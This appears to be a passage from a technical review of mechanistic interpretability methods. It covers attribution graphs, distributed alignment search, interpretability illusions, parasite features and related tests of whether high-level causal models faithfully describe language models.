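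2. Choose a prompt and run the original network on it. Wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output, add an *error node* that supplies the difference. Fix the attention patterns (which tokens each head reads from, and how much) at the values they took on this prompt.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later feature and to the output. With the attention patterns and the scaling of the activations fixed, the contributions to each feature simply add up.
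4. Remove the features and connections that have little influence on the output. What remains is an *attribution graph*.
5. Label the features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token. Removing the less influential features usually makes a graph ten times smaller and reduces the share of the behaviour it explains by about 20 percent. Even then, a graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, so the published diagrams are much simpler than the graphs they summarise.

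After step 2, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on the chosen prompt, but the error nodes guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence of faithfulness. Without the error nodes, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had left out prompts the original got wrong and easy prompts, where it was more than 80 percent confident. The features reproduced the MLP outputs with an average error of about 22 percent in Haiku, compared with 11.5 percent in the small model.

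### Two examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it correctly wrote "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Together with features for "capital", these activate features that raise the score of "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin operates alongside this one. Leaving out the direct route gives a high-level model with one intermediate variable, the state:

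state = state containing the city, answer = capital of the state

To test it, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original network and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". This is much like an interchange intervention on the state variable, and the high-level model predicts this result. Some replacements that were not US states also worked, but the researchers had to activate their features more strongly.

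In the graph for 36 + 59, some of Haiku's features estimate the sum, while others find its last digit using what amounts to a lookup table in which 6 and 9 give 5. The network combines the two results to get 95. This doesn't look like the method taught in schools, which adds the last digits and carries a one.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing the features for a number ending in 6. Haiku answered 98, as if it had kept the rough size of the sum but added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. The high-level model correctly separates the last digit from the size of the sum, but it doesn't reliably predict the last digit after an intervention.

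### How well the graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs more systematically by switching off individual features in the original network and measuring the effect on later features. The order of the effects by strength largely matched the graphs, with a rank correlation of 0.72 (where 1 is a perfect match).

In another test, they made the same change in the replacement model and the original, then compared the results layer by layer. One layer later, the two sets of activations had changed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (where 1 means identical directions). The differences grew over later layers, and the replacement model became especially poor at predicting the size of an effect. A graph may therefore be inaccurate over a long chain of steps even if each short step is accurate.

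The tests of individual examples were less strict. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features and checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction. They also typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. The experiment's design guaranteed that some effects on intermediate features would agree with the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues regard the effects on Haiku's final output as the best evidence.

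Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and even those graphs captured only a small fraction of what the network was doing. One example suggests that Haiku sometimes plans ahead when writing rhyming couplets. In about half of the poems they examined, the researchers found that it activated features for the final rhyming word before starting the second line.

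Many of the failures involve attention. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose B, for 1945. The attribution graph traced this answer to features active after the label "(B)", but it didn't show how the network had identified that label as the right one. In Chinchilla, the correct letter heads perform this step by matching queries to keys. Attribution graphs leave it out because the method treats attention patterns as given.

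### Results on larger and newer models

Researchers have run interchange interventions on models with up to 405 billion parameters. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) uses short stories in which two characters act separately and may not know what the other has done. It proposes that Llama-3-70B-Instruct tracks the characters' beliefs by storing a label next to a piece of information and a copy of the label elsewhere. When a question calls for the information, attention uses the copy to find it.

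The researchers repeated their interchange interventions on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which is from another model family, and the results pointed to the same mechanism. These tests were less thorough than those on the original model. Each experiment used 80 samples, which leaves a margin of error of about 15 percentage points by the standard formula for a fixed number of tests. The researchers also lacked the computing power to swap subspaces in these two models, so they swapped complete sets of activations instead. Swapping complete sets can show where information is stored, but not whether the network keeps it separate from everything else stored there.

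Most of the studies from 2026 also concern short prompts with a clear right answer. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts using ordinary base-10 addition. To find the month six months after August, such an algorithm would compute 8 + 6 = 14 and convert 14 to February, rather than count around a circle of twelve. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) used DAS to show that differences between numbers and differences between units affect a model's answer as separate variables. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applied DAS to pronouns, and *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) applied it to grammar across languages.

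Some searches for high-level causal models fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in arithmetic problems with four-digit numbers in two versions of a language model. On new problems, swapping what the method identified as the carry produced the predicted answer only 1.6 percent of the time in one version and 12.5 percent in the other.

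DAS can find a carry when a network has one. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) trained a small recurrent network to add four-digit binary numbers, and DAS located its carries with an IIA of 99.1 percent. The language model may add without using the textbook algorithm, as Haiku seems to do by combining the sum's approximate size with its last digit. But the failed search doesn't prove this, since the model may represent the carry somewhere else or in a way that no rotation can isolate.

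### The cost of searching

DAS takes a lot of computation mainly because researchers don't know in advance which layers and token positions to search. They have to train new rotations for each layer and position they test, and a single rotation of Alpaca's activations has 16.8 million adjustable numbers. Chang and colleagues' method, PLOT, narrows the search before this training begins.

PLOT first swaps the value of each variable in the algorithm and records how the output changes. It then does the same with the activations at many candidate places in the network. If swapping a variable and swapping the activations at a place have similar effects, that place probably realises the variable. PLOT matches all the variables to all the places at once using *optimal transport*, a mathematical method for pairing up two collections with the least total mismatch. It can then divide the best places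 into smaller parts and repeat the matching. Researchers can use the resulting alignment directly, or run DAS only in the places that PLOT selects.

Chang and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters. Each prompt stated the colour of something, then asked for that colour in a multiple-choice question. The algorithm's two variables were the position of the right answer and its letter.

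| Method | Position (IIA) | Letter (IIA) | Average (IIA) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS at every layer | 92% | 87% | 90% | 510 minutes |
| DAS where PLOT suggests | 88% | 87% | 88% | 25 minutes |
| PLOT alone | 76% | 96% | 86% | 68 minutes |
| Learned mask | 77% | 94% | 86% | 15 minutes |

The mask in the last row is an existing method that learns which coordinates to swap without learning a rotation. It was the fastest of the four methods and almost as accurate on average, so PLOT's twentyfold speed-up over DAS makes it look better than a comparison with the mask would. PLOT did better at finding the position of the answer, where combining it with DAS gave 88 percent, compared with 77 percent for the mask. Chang and colleagues have not yet tried PLOT on larger language models, and they say that doing so will need further engineering.

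In one run, the combined method found the position at layer 17 of 26 and the letter at layer 24. The program for Chinchilla follows the same order, first identifying the correct item and then copying its label. The two models may therefore share a similar high-level model for this task, although they are from different years and one is about 35 times larger.

A different drawback of attribution graphs is that people have to label and group the features. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to do this instead. The results were useful on 15 reference graphs, all from a single model, although the grouping method ignored each feature's position in the network and its connections to other features.

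### Is the search provably hard?

In *circuit discovery*, researchers look for the smallest part of a network that performs a task well enough. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes this as finding a minimal subgraph of the network's computational graph. There are too many subgraphs to check them all, so researchers use approximate methods. The circuits they find can depend heavily on how they measure performance and where they set the threshold.

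Counting the candidate models shows only that trying them all is impractical. A hardness proof also applies to cleverer methods, because it shows that any fast method would solve another problem that computer scientists believe to be hard. A standard argument of this kind applies even to checking a high-level model that someone has already found.

The *satisfiability* problem is to decide whether any combination of values for n yes-or-no variables makes a logical formula true. We can build a network that outputs 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, because 1 − x computes "not x" and ReLU(x + y − 1) computes "x and y". The high-level model "the output is always 0" is exactly true of this network on all yes-or-no inputs only if no combination makes the formula true. A fast, general way to check exact faithfulness would therefore solve satisfiability.

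This argument depends on the assumption that P ≠ NP, which implies that no method solves every satisfiability problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has proved or refuted this assumption.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) show in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that many versions of circuit discovery itself are intractable for networks made of MLPs, and that some remain so even if the circuit is small. The basic results also assume that P ≠ NP. Those about small circuits need the stronger assumption that FPT ≠ W[1]. This implies, for example, that finding k people in a crowd who all know one another gets harder so quickly as k grows that no single power of the crowd's size can describe the time needed for every k.

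The satisfiability argument no longer supports the stronger claim that checking exact faithfulness takes exponential time in the worst case. Before October 2026, that claim could rest on the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which held that the time needed to solve the hardest satisfiability problems grows exponentially with n. AI systems have since refuted the hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Any other claims that depend on the hypothesis have also lost their support, and FPT ≠ W[1], which used to follow from it, is now a separate conjecture.

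The refutation doesn't make the problem easy. For instance, a running time of 2^(n/log₂ n) grows more slowly than the hypothesis allowed but is still about 2¹⁰⁰ steps for n = 1,000.

The remaining results concern the worst case. If their assumptions hold, no fast method works on every possible network, including those designed to be difficult. Trained networks may be much easier, just as software routinely solves large satisfiability problems that arise in engineering. Researchers also rarely need exact faithfulness on every input, and a few hundred random tests are enough to estimate how often a high-level model is wrong. None of these results rules out finding a small, approximately faithful model of a trained language model.

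## Can a high-level model pass the tests and still be false?

An interchange intervention tests a high-level model and an alignment map together. A flexible enough map can produce the predicted result whatever the network does on its own, so a high score with such a map is weak evidence about the network. Even with a simple map, a high-level model can correctly predict the result of every intervention researchers try and still describe a process the network never uses when nobody intervenes.

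### Alignment maps without limits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we can use any reversible alignment map, every algorithm that solves a network's task passes every interchange test on that network. The proof needs five assumptions:

1. We could in principle list all the possible inputs one by one. This is true of texts, because each is a finite string of tokens.
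2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that makes it the network's clear first choice.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, in the right order, with room to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task, so it agrees with the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

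The network that adds three digits shows how the proof works. Its middle layer computes h₁ = a + b, h₂ = a − b and h₃ = c, and its output is h₁ + h₃. Suppose we want to show that the network first computes T = b + c. No two inputs produce the same activations, so a map can replace the three activations with three new coordinates that each identify the whole input. For the input (4, 5, 6), all three could be 0.456. We assign the first coordinate to T and calculate T's value from its last two digits, 5 + 6 = 11.

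Now we take (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source. Swapping the first coordinate gives (0.456, 0.123, 0.123). No input produces this mixture, so the map can convert it back into any activations that aren't already in use. The algorithm predicts 1 + 11 = 12, so we choose activations that make the network return 12, such as h₁ = 5.3, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = 6.7. Infinitely many settings give 12, so an unused one is always available. The full proof repeats this at each layer.

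The alignment map alone makes the high-level model pass. It amounts to a table with an entry for every combination of base and source inputs, and we fill in each entry by consulting the algorithm we are supposed to be testing. The theorem therefore shows that passing interchange tests is no evidence for a high-level model unless something limits the map, but it doesn't show that such models are false.

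Although ReLU can erase differences between inputs, Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption holds with probability 1 for a transformer with random initial weights, if we ignore rounding. Any two given texts produce identical activations only if the weights satisfy an exact coincidence, which has probability zero. There are infinitely many pairs of texts, but they can be listed, so the probability that any pair produces identical activations is at most the sum of these zeros, which is zero. The proof covers transformers only before training. In the small MLPs they studied, Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs with the same activations.

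### A perfect score on a random network

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on language models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In each prompt, two people find something and one gives it to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The high-level algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The maps were reversible neural networks with up to eight layers.

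With these maps, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) reached 100 percent on models with random weights, at every size. Those models can't do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption. After training, only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters could do the task. The maps also aligned the algorithm with the two smaller trained models, though less accurately.

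Sutter and colleagues got similar results with the puzzle about two pairs of objects. When they used linear maps on a small trained network, the IIA fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested where the network stored the comparisons. With non-linear maps, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where they were stored. Non-linear maps also reached over 80 percent on an untrained network. But an algorithm that copies the first object scored about 50 percent with every kind of map. They suspect that their maps were too small to use the information, which was present in the activations.

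In the experiments with names, the learned maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but the IIA was low when the names were absent from training. Testing on new material can therefore expose at least some of these false alignments, as it did for the untrained network in the Alpaca study.

### Are linear maps enough?

A natural response is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, which can't store a separate entry for every pair of inputs. In the largest Pythia model, a linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model got better at the task, while the eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that this favours linear maps, but say they can't justify it formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

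The restriction works only if networks store their variables linearly. Researchers have found language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix, and other work suggests that models encode some grammatical structure non-linearly. A linear map can still handle a circle, because it can swap both coordinates at once and so replace one day with another. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn count a feature with several dimensions as linear if it behaves properly under addition and scaling. The recurrent networks mentioned earlier are a clearer exception, because no linear map can separate their stored sequences.

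Researchers therefore face what Sutter and colleagues call the *non-linear representation dilemma*, in which linear maps may miss variables that are really there and unrestricted maps find variables everywhere. An intermediate option is to report the simplest map that reaches a given accuracy, which would distinguish the trained model from the random one. As the largest Pythia model trained, simpler maps became sufficient, and by the end a map with one or two layers gave a perfect alignment. But nobody has established how much extra complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies. Researchers who used probes to read information from activations had the same debate and never settled it.

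### Several models of one network

Even with a sensible limit on maps, more than one high-level model may pass the tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough to check every candidate explanation. Different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also aligned with the same network, and one algorithm could align with different parts of it. The evidence did not single out one explanation, so in statistical terms the explanation was not *identifiable*.

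The number of explanations that fit a network's behavior can grow quickly. Suppose part of a network receives two yes-or-no signals that are never both on for any real input. We could describe this part as computing "at least one is on" or "exactly one is on", since the two differ only when both signals are on. A network with ten such parts has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 descriptions. Several circuits can also fit the same behavior. If any one of three identical activations is enough to turn on the output, seven different groups of them reproduce the network's answers.

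Some of these disagreements are easy to settle. If we set both signals to "on", at most one of the two descriptions predicts the result. Other models don't disagree. One of the two successful algorithms for Alpaca is a simplification of the other. In the adding network, the algorithms that start with a + b and with b + c are both exactly true after suitable rotations, and they don't contradict each other because they make predictions about different interventions. Having several compatible models is a problem for anyone who wants to know *the* algorithm a network uses, but it doesn't count against the existence of small faithful models and, if anything, makes them easier to find.

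A forum post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, describes a more troubling case. In a simple version, a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, copies x₁ into its middle activation, and outputs that activation. If the inputs are always equal, a high-level model that copies x₂ rather than x₁ passes every test, because the middle activation also equals x₂. But when the inputs differ, as in (0, 1), the network returns 0 while the high-level model predicts 1.

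One commenter suggested adding the condition "x₁ = x₂" to the high-level model. The post's author agreed that this would make the model's predictions correct, but said it still wouldn't be a good explanation because x₂ plays no part in producing the output. On this view, a model can predict correctly for all its stated inputs and still be unfaithful to the network's mechanism. This standard is stricter than matching the effects of interventions. To find out which input the network uses, a researcher has to test cases where x₁ and x₂ differ.

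### When do two accounts count as the same?

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two accounts are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, "at least one is on" and "exactly one is on" are not equivalent, because some networks implement only one of them, although both can fit a particular network.

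Nobody can check every possible implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with a score they call *congruity*:

1. For each of two networks, make a variant by altering components that don't matter for the task.
2. Check whether each network's activations resemble those of its own variant more closely than those of the other network. Activations are similar if a linear map can convert one set into the other with little error.
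3. Repeat many times. The score is 0 if the networks always resemble their own variants more closely, and 1 if they do so only half the time.

They first tried this on transformers that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks from each. Networks built from the same program had high congruity. It averaged 0.43 between networks built from different sorting programs, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. The score therefore seems to capture degrees of similarity as well as exact matches.

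Earlier research had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits to name the person who receives something. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Pythia models of different sizes matched one another, which suggests that researchers could study this behaviour in a model with 160 million parameters and apply the results to one with 2.8 billion. However, two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models.

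Congruity can indicate that two networks work the same way, but not how they work, and researchers can't use it to choose between two accounts of a single network. They also need to know in advance which components they can safely alter. As Sun and Toneva point out, the definition still depends on limiting the alignment maps. Without a limit, almost every network would implement every account, and the comparison would be uninformative.

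### Interpretability illusions

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that swaps along a single direction can mislead researchers too. They illustrate this with a small network much like the following one, which simply returns its input, x. It has three middle activations,

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The network carries x to the output through h₃. It ignores h₁, and h₂ is *dormant*, meaning that it could affect the output but stays at zero for every input.

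Suppose the base is 3 and the source is 7, and we swap along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The two inputs differ by 4 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂, so the swap adds 2 to each. Now h₂ is 2, and the output is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, just as if we had copied h₃ from the source. The swap carried the difference from h₁, which the network ignores, into h₂, which is normally 0. A researcher who searched only h₁ and h₂ would wrongly conclude that the network stores x along this direction and uses it from there. Makelov and colleagues call this an *interpretability illusion*.

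They found the same effect in a language model that had to choose between two names. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares two of their results. Swapping one direction in an MLP reduced the gap between the names' scores by 46.7 percent, while swapping all of that MLP's activations changed it by only 8 percent. In the small network, too, copying part of the activations has a larger effect than copying all of them. If we copy both h₁ and h₂ from the source, h₂ stays at zero and the output stays at 3.

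Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the ignored part of the direction and repeating the swap. In the small network, this leaves only h₂, which is zero for both inputs, so the effect disappears. They also check whether inputs differ much less along the dormant part than along the ignored part. Comparing the effect of swapping a direction with the effect of swapping all the activations is less conclusive, because the direction they considered genuine also had a larger effect than a full swap.

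In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argue that a direction can be a genuine variable even if later layers ignore part of it. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.) Suppose a network stores x in two activations, h₁ = x and h₂ = x, and the next layer reads only h₁. The direction along which x varies lies halfway between the h₁ and h₂ axes, so half of what we swap has no effect. But the swap still sets h₁ to the value it takes on the source input, and the output changes for the right reason. So changing ignored activations doesn't prove that a swap is wrong. The reply is convincing on this point, but it doesn't justify the swap in the first example, which gives h₂ a value that no input produces.

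### Parasite features

In the illusions, the swap relies on an activation that is normally silent. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a swap can also rely on a direction that the network uses all the time. They start with a language model that correctly chooses "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one, and add a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine. The rest of the network doesn't use this neuron, so the model's behaviour doesn't change.

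Suppose the new neuron is −2 for masculine subjects and +2 for feminine ones, while another direction in the same layer is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. We take a sentence about a man as the base and one about a woman as the source, and swap along the direction at 45 degrees to both. The two sentences differ by 4 in gender and 0 in number, so the swap adds 2 to both the gender and number values of the base.

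| | Gender | Number | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "the man" | −2 | −1 | is |
| Source: "the woman" | 2 | −1 | is |
| Base after the swap | 0 | 1 | are |

Both subjects are singular, but the swap makes the model output "are". It looks as if the model contains a variable that makes verbs plural after feminine subjects. Sutter and colleagues call this apparent variable a *parasite feature*. It combines a *discriminative direction*, which separates the inputs, with a *steering direction*, which controls the output, although the model never connects the two.

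This high-level model fails an easier test, because the network writes "is" after "the woman" without any intervention. The error would be harder to notice if all the masculine subjects in the test sentences were singular and all the feminine ones plural, because the high-level model would be right about every ordinary sentence and every swap between the two groups.

A rotation can move number by only half the difference in gender in this example. If the gender neuron were −1 or +1, the swap would leave number at 0, on the border between "is" and "are". More general linear maps can amplify the change. Let k be the amount that the steering direction moves for each unit of difference along the discriminative direction. A swap between groups has to move the steering value far enough to change the answer, while a swap within a group has to leave the answer alone. A suitable k exists if

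(m + t) / 2D < gap / spread

Here m is the largest steering value that any input produces, t is the value beyond which the output is settled, and D is the smallest distance from any input to the midpoint between the groups. The gap is the smallest distance between any input's steering value and the threshold t (or −t), and the spread is the largest difference within a group along the discriminative direction. Sutter and colleagues prove that when this condition holds, a linear map can make the parasite pass the interchange tests, provided the high-level model is right when nobody intervenes. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

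### Parasites in real language models

Sutter and colleagues then searched for parasites using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. These maps rotated the activations and could then stretch and mix two of the new coordinates. The researchers first trained these maps to make the subject's gender control the verb's number in Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, and the swaps had strong effects. In Qwen2-1.5B, swaps at the best layer typically multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for a plain rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, a plain rotation did as well as the more flexible map, multiplying the odds by about 13.

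Sutter and colleagues regard this parasite as harmless because no researcher would seriously propose that gender controls number in English verbs. Their second example is more worrying because the high-level model is plausible. Under this hypothesis, a language model adding two-digit numbers has a variable for whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 requires a carry, while 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If we copy this variable's value from the second sum into the first, the answer should change from 91 to 81.

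Llama-3.1-8B gets more than 99 percent of such sums right, so its answers match this algorithm's when nobody intervenes. Earlier researchers couldn't find the carry with rotations, but the slightly more flexible maps found something that produced the predicted answers on at least 96.6 percent of new problems. That result would normally count as strong support for the algorithm.

Three further checks suggest that it was a parasite. The researchers trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by each number from 1 to 9, and again reached at least 96.6 percent for every number. A swap could turn 91 into 88 as easily as into 81, although no sensible method of addition has a carry worth three. They also moved the activations to many points in the plane that the map had found. Sums with a carry were separated from sums without one along one diagonal, but the answer changed along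 the other. In the same test on genuine subject-verb agreement, singular sentences lay inside the region that produced singular verbs, and plural sentences lay inside the region that produced plural verbs.

Finally, they removed the plane. Llama's accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing random planes left it at about 99.1 percent. Networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so this doesn't fully prove that the plane was unused. The high score was not good evidence for a carry variable, though Llama may still have a real one somewhere else, perhaps in a non-linear form.

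### What would rule out false models?

Limiting maps to single neurons would exclude the gender parasite, because swapping the gender neuron alone has no effect. It would also exclude every variable that a network spreads over many neurons. Allowing only rotations is a compromise, and searching with rotations didn't find the false carry in Llama. But the swap in the table uses only a rotation, so this limit doesn't exclude every false model.

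Testing on new inputs catches maps that have memorised their training examples, but it doesn't reliably catch parasites, because the directions they depend on separate new inputs just as well as old ones. Sutter and colleagues showed this with short reviews that called a film or a meal good or bad. They trained a map to make the topic control the model's judgement of whether the review was positive or negative. On nouns and adjectives that weren't in the training examples, swapping the topic still made the intended judgement about 37 times more likely relative to the other. More demanding tests would separate variables that usually go together, for example by including masculine plural and feminine singular subjects.

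A third possible requirement is that swaps keep activations within their normal range. This would exclude the first illusion, where h₂ leaves zero. Satchel Grant and colleagues distinguish between departures from normal activations that are harmless and those that activate hidden pathways. But *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that a swap along one direction never changes the activations by more than the full difference between base and source, so checking the size of the change may reveal nothing.

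Checking that the activations are normal isn't enough either. Suppose gender and number are each −1 or +1, and we use the coordinates "gender" and "number minus gender". For "the man", these are −1 and 0. If we copy in the gender of "the woman" and keep the second coordinate at 0, both gender and number become +1. Those are the values for "the women", so the result is normal, but the swap has changed number as well, even though "the man" and "the woman" differ only in gender.

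Removing a proposed variable can also mislead. If we remove the 45-degree direction from the network in the table, number changes from −1 to +0.5 for "the man", and the model writes "are". This error comes from losing part of the genuine information about number, but it would look like evidence that the network uses the parasite. Disturbing the unmapped activations would expose this parasite, because they contain the rest of the information about number. This test would be less decisive for the carry, since the algorithm for addition also has to keep track of the digits.

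No one has shown that these requirements, alone or combined, are enough to exclude false models while keeping the true ones. This is partly because researchers lack an exact definition of what they want to exclude. A parasite joins two directions that "operate independently" in the network, but Sutter and colleagues describe this independence only informally. They suggest that it generally holds if the directions represent unrelated concepts, or if moving along one doesn't affect how the network responds to the other. Neither condition is necessary, since a network might process two related concepts separately. Without a precise definition of independence, researchers can show that a particular model is parasitic, but they can't prove that a test would catch every parasite.

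## How much of a network's behaviour can one simple model cover?

Any short explanation leaves something out, and Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in their AI Frontiers essay that it leaves out what matters most. They think much of a large network's complexity is for handling unusual cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer. An explanation of the typical cases would miss the unusual ones, which are often where a system does harm. They also quote Bob Rehder, a New York University professor, who warns that people looking for explanations search for general patterns and may overlook exceptions.

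Researchers can measure how much of a network's behaviour a simple model has to miss. In the spoiled adding network, for example, the high-level model "add a and b, then add c" correctly predicts the result of every swap of h₁ on 70 percent of inputs, but is off by one when a and b in the base input differ by 5 or more. Two exceptions fix this: add 1 if a is larger than b by at least 5, and subtract 1 if b is larger than a by at least 5. The longer model correctly predicts the result of every swap of h₁ on all inputs.

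Faithfulness, coverage (the share of inputs a model applies to) and size therefore trade off against one another. Two extra rules give full coverage in this network, but a trained network might need anywhere from a few to millions.

### Combining several simple models

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which it learned to do correctly for all 1,000 combinations. They then used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find how much of the addition the model had done at each of its 12 layers.

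Up to layer 4, they could swap each of the three numbers separately, so the network had not yet added anything. By layer 11, they could swap only the complete sum. Between these layers, every hypothesis about a partial sum held for only some swaps. The best hypothesis was that the network adds the first two numbers first. It probably did best because the network reads from left to right, so it can use the first number, but not the third, when it processes the second.

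An intermediate score like this is hard to interpret, because the high-level model might be right about most inputs and wrong about the rest, or misleading about all of them. Pîslar and colleagues therefore built *combined models*, which use different simple models for different inputs. For example, a network might start by adding the first two numbers when the first number is small, and the last two when it is larger. Inputs that no simple model explains go to a trivial model, which computes the answer directly from the input. The trivial model is always right, but it includes no intermediate steps.

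To assign the inputs, they tried swaps in both directions between every pair of inputs. For each simple model, they started with the inputs that did best and added more until the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) fell to a chosen minimum. They assigned the largest set to its model, then repeated the procedure with the rest.

At layer 7, combined models covered more inputs than single ones when the required IIA was 90 percent or higher, but not when it was 80 percent. The second task was to evaluate 64 logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)". When Pîslar and colleagues required perfect faithfulness at layer 10, each single model covered at most half the inputs, while one combination covered 75 percent and another covered 88 percent. When they required only 80 percent faithfulness, each single model covered all the inputs.

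These gains have two drawbacks that the coverage figures don't show. First, the IIA counts only swaps between inputs assigned to the same model, so if two models each take half of the inputs, half of all possible pairs go untested. Second, the assignment is a list of inputs rather than a rule. Recording which of three models applies to each of 64 expressions takes about 101 bits, while listing the 64 correct answers takes only 64. The combined model predicts the results of well over a thousand swaps as well as the answers, but it is not obviously a compact description.

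### Finding where a model is right

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for a pattern in the inputs that a high-level model explains. They draw a graph with a point for each input that the network answers correctly, and connect two points if swaps in both directions between those inputs give the predicted results. The high-level model is perfectly faithful on any *clique*, a set of inputs in which every pair is connected. Because a few failed swaps can break up a large clique, the researchers accept sets in which at least 98 percent of the pairs are connected. They then train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to the set.

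Li and colleagues first tested a version of GPT-2 Small that had learned to evaluate "(p and q) or r", where p, q and r are simple facts about six symbols. They deliberately started with a high-level model with only one variable, the final answer. Swapping this variable at one place in layer 7 worked about 78 percent of the time. In the graph, the inputs fell into two groups, according to whether "p and q" was true. Swaps nearly always worked within each group but often failed between the groups.

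This is because the place holds r instead of the final answer. We can check this by calculating the score a place holding only r would get if p, q and r were each true half the time. When r is true in the source input, the swap makes the answer true, as predicted. When r is false there, the swap gives the predicted answer only if "p and q" has the same value in both inputs, which happens 62.5 percent of the time. The expected score is therefore about 81 percent, close to the measured one.

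The failures revealed a missing variable, "p and q". Li and colleagues added it, repeated the procedure, and found p as a separate variable at an earlier layer. This showed that the network doesn't use the equivalent formula "(p or r) and (q or r)". The spoiled adding network's two exceptions also come from one omitted variable, though they look like unrelated corrections. That variable is a − b, which the network stores in h₂.

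In the second test, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions such as "Who filled a cup?" The hypothesis was that the model first finds the right statement's position in the list and then looks up the name. Only 24 percent of input pairs were connected. In most of the well-explained inputs, the right statement was one of the first three or the last. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern by checking each position by hand.

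A simple rule based on these four positions selected inputs on which the IIA was 90 percent. A classifier that used the network's own features reached 98 percent, but its boundary is harder to describe, and using the classifier requires running part of the network.

The third test shows that a high score within a region can be almost meaningless. Li and colleagues looked for a variable in Llama-3.1-8B that represents the language spoken in a city. The best candidate had an IIA of only 14.3 percent overall, but about 98 percent among English-speaking cities alone and among Spanish-speaking cities alone. If we swap the language between two English-speaking cities, the high-level model predicts that nothing will change, so activations with no effect at all would pass. They conclude that the candidate doesn't represent language in general. High faithfulness within a region is evidence for a variable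 only if the variable takes different values there.

So far, the method has worked on fairly simple hypotheses, mostly with one variable. Li and colleagues expect large regions of high faithfulness to be harder to find when several variables interact. Researchers still have to supply the task and a first guess.

### Scoring an explanation by the proof it gives

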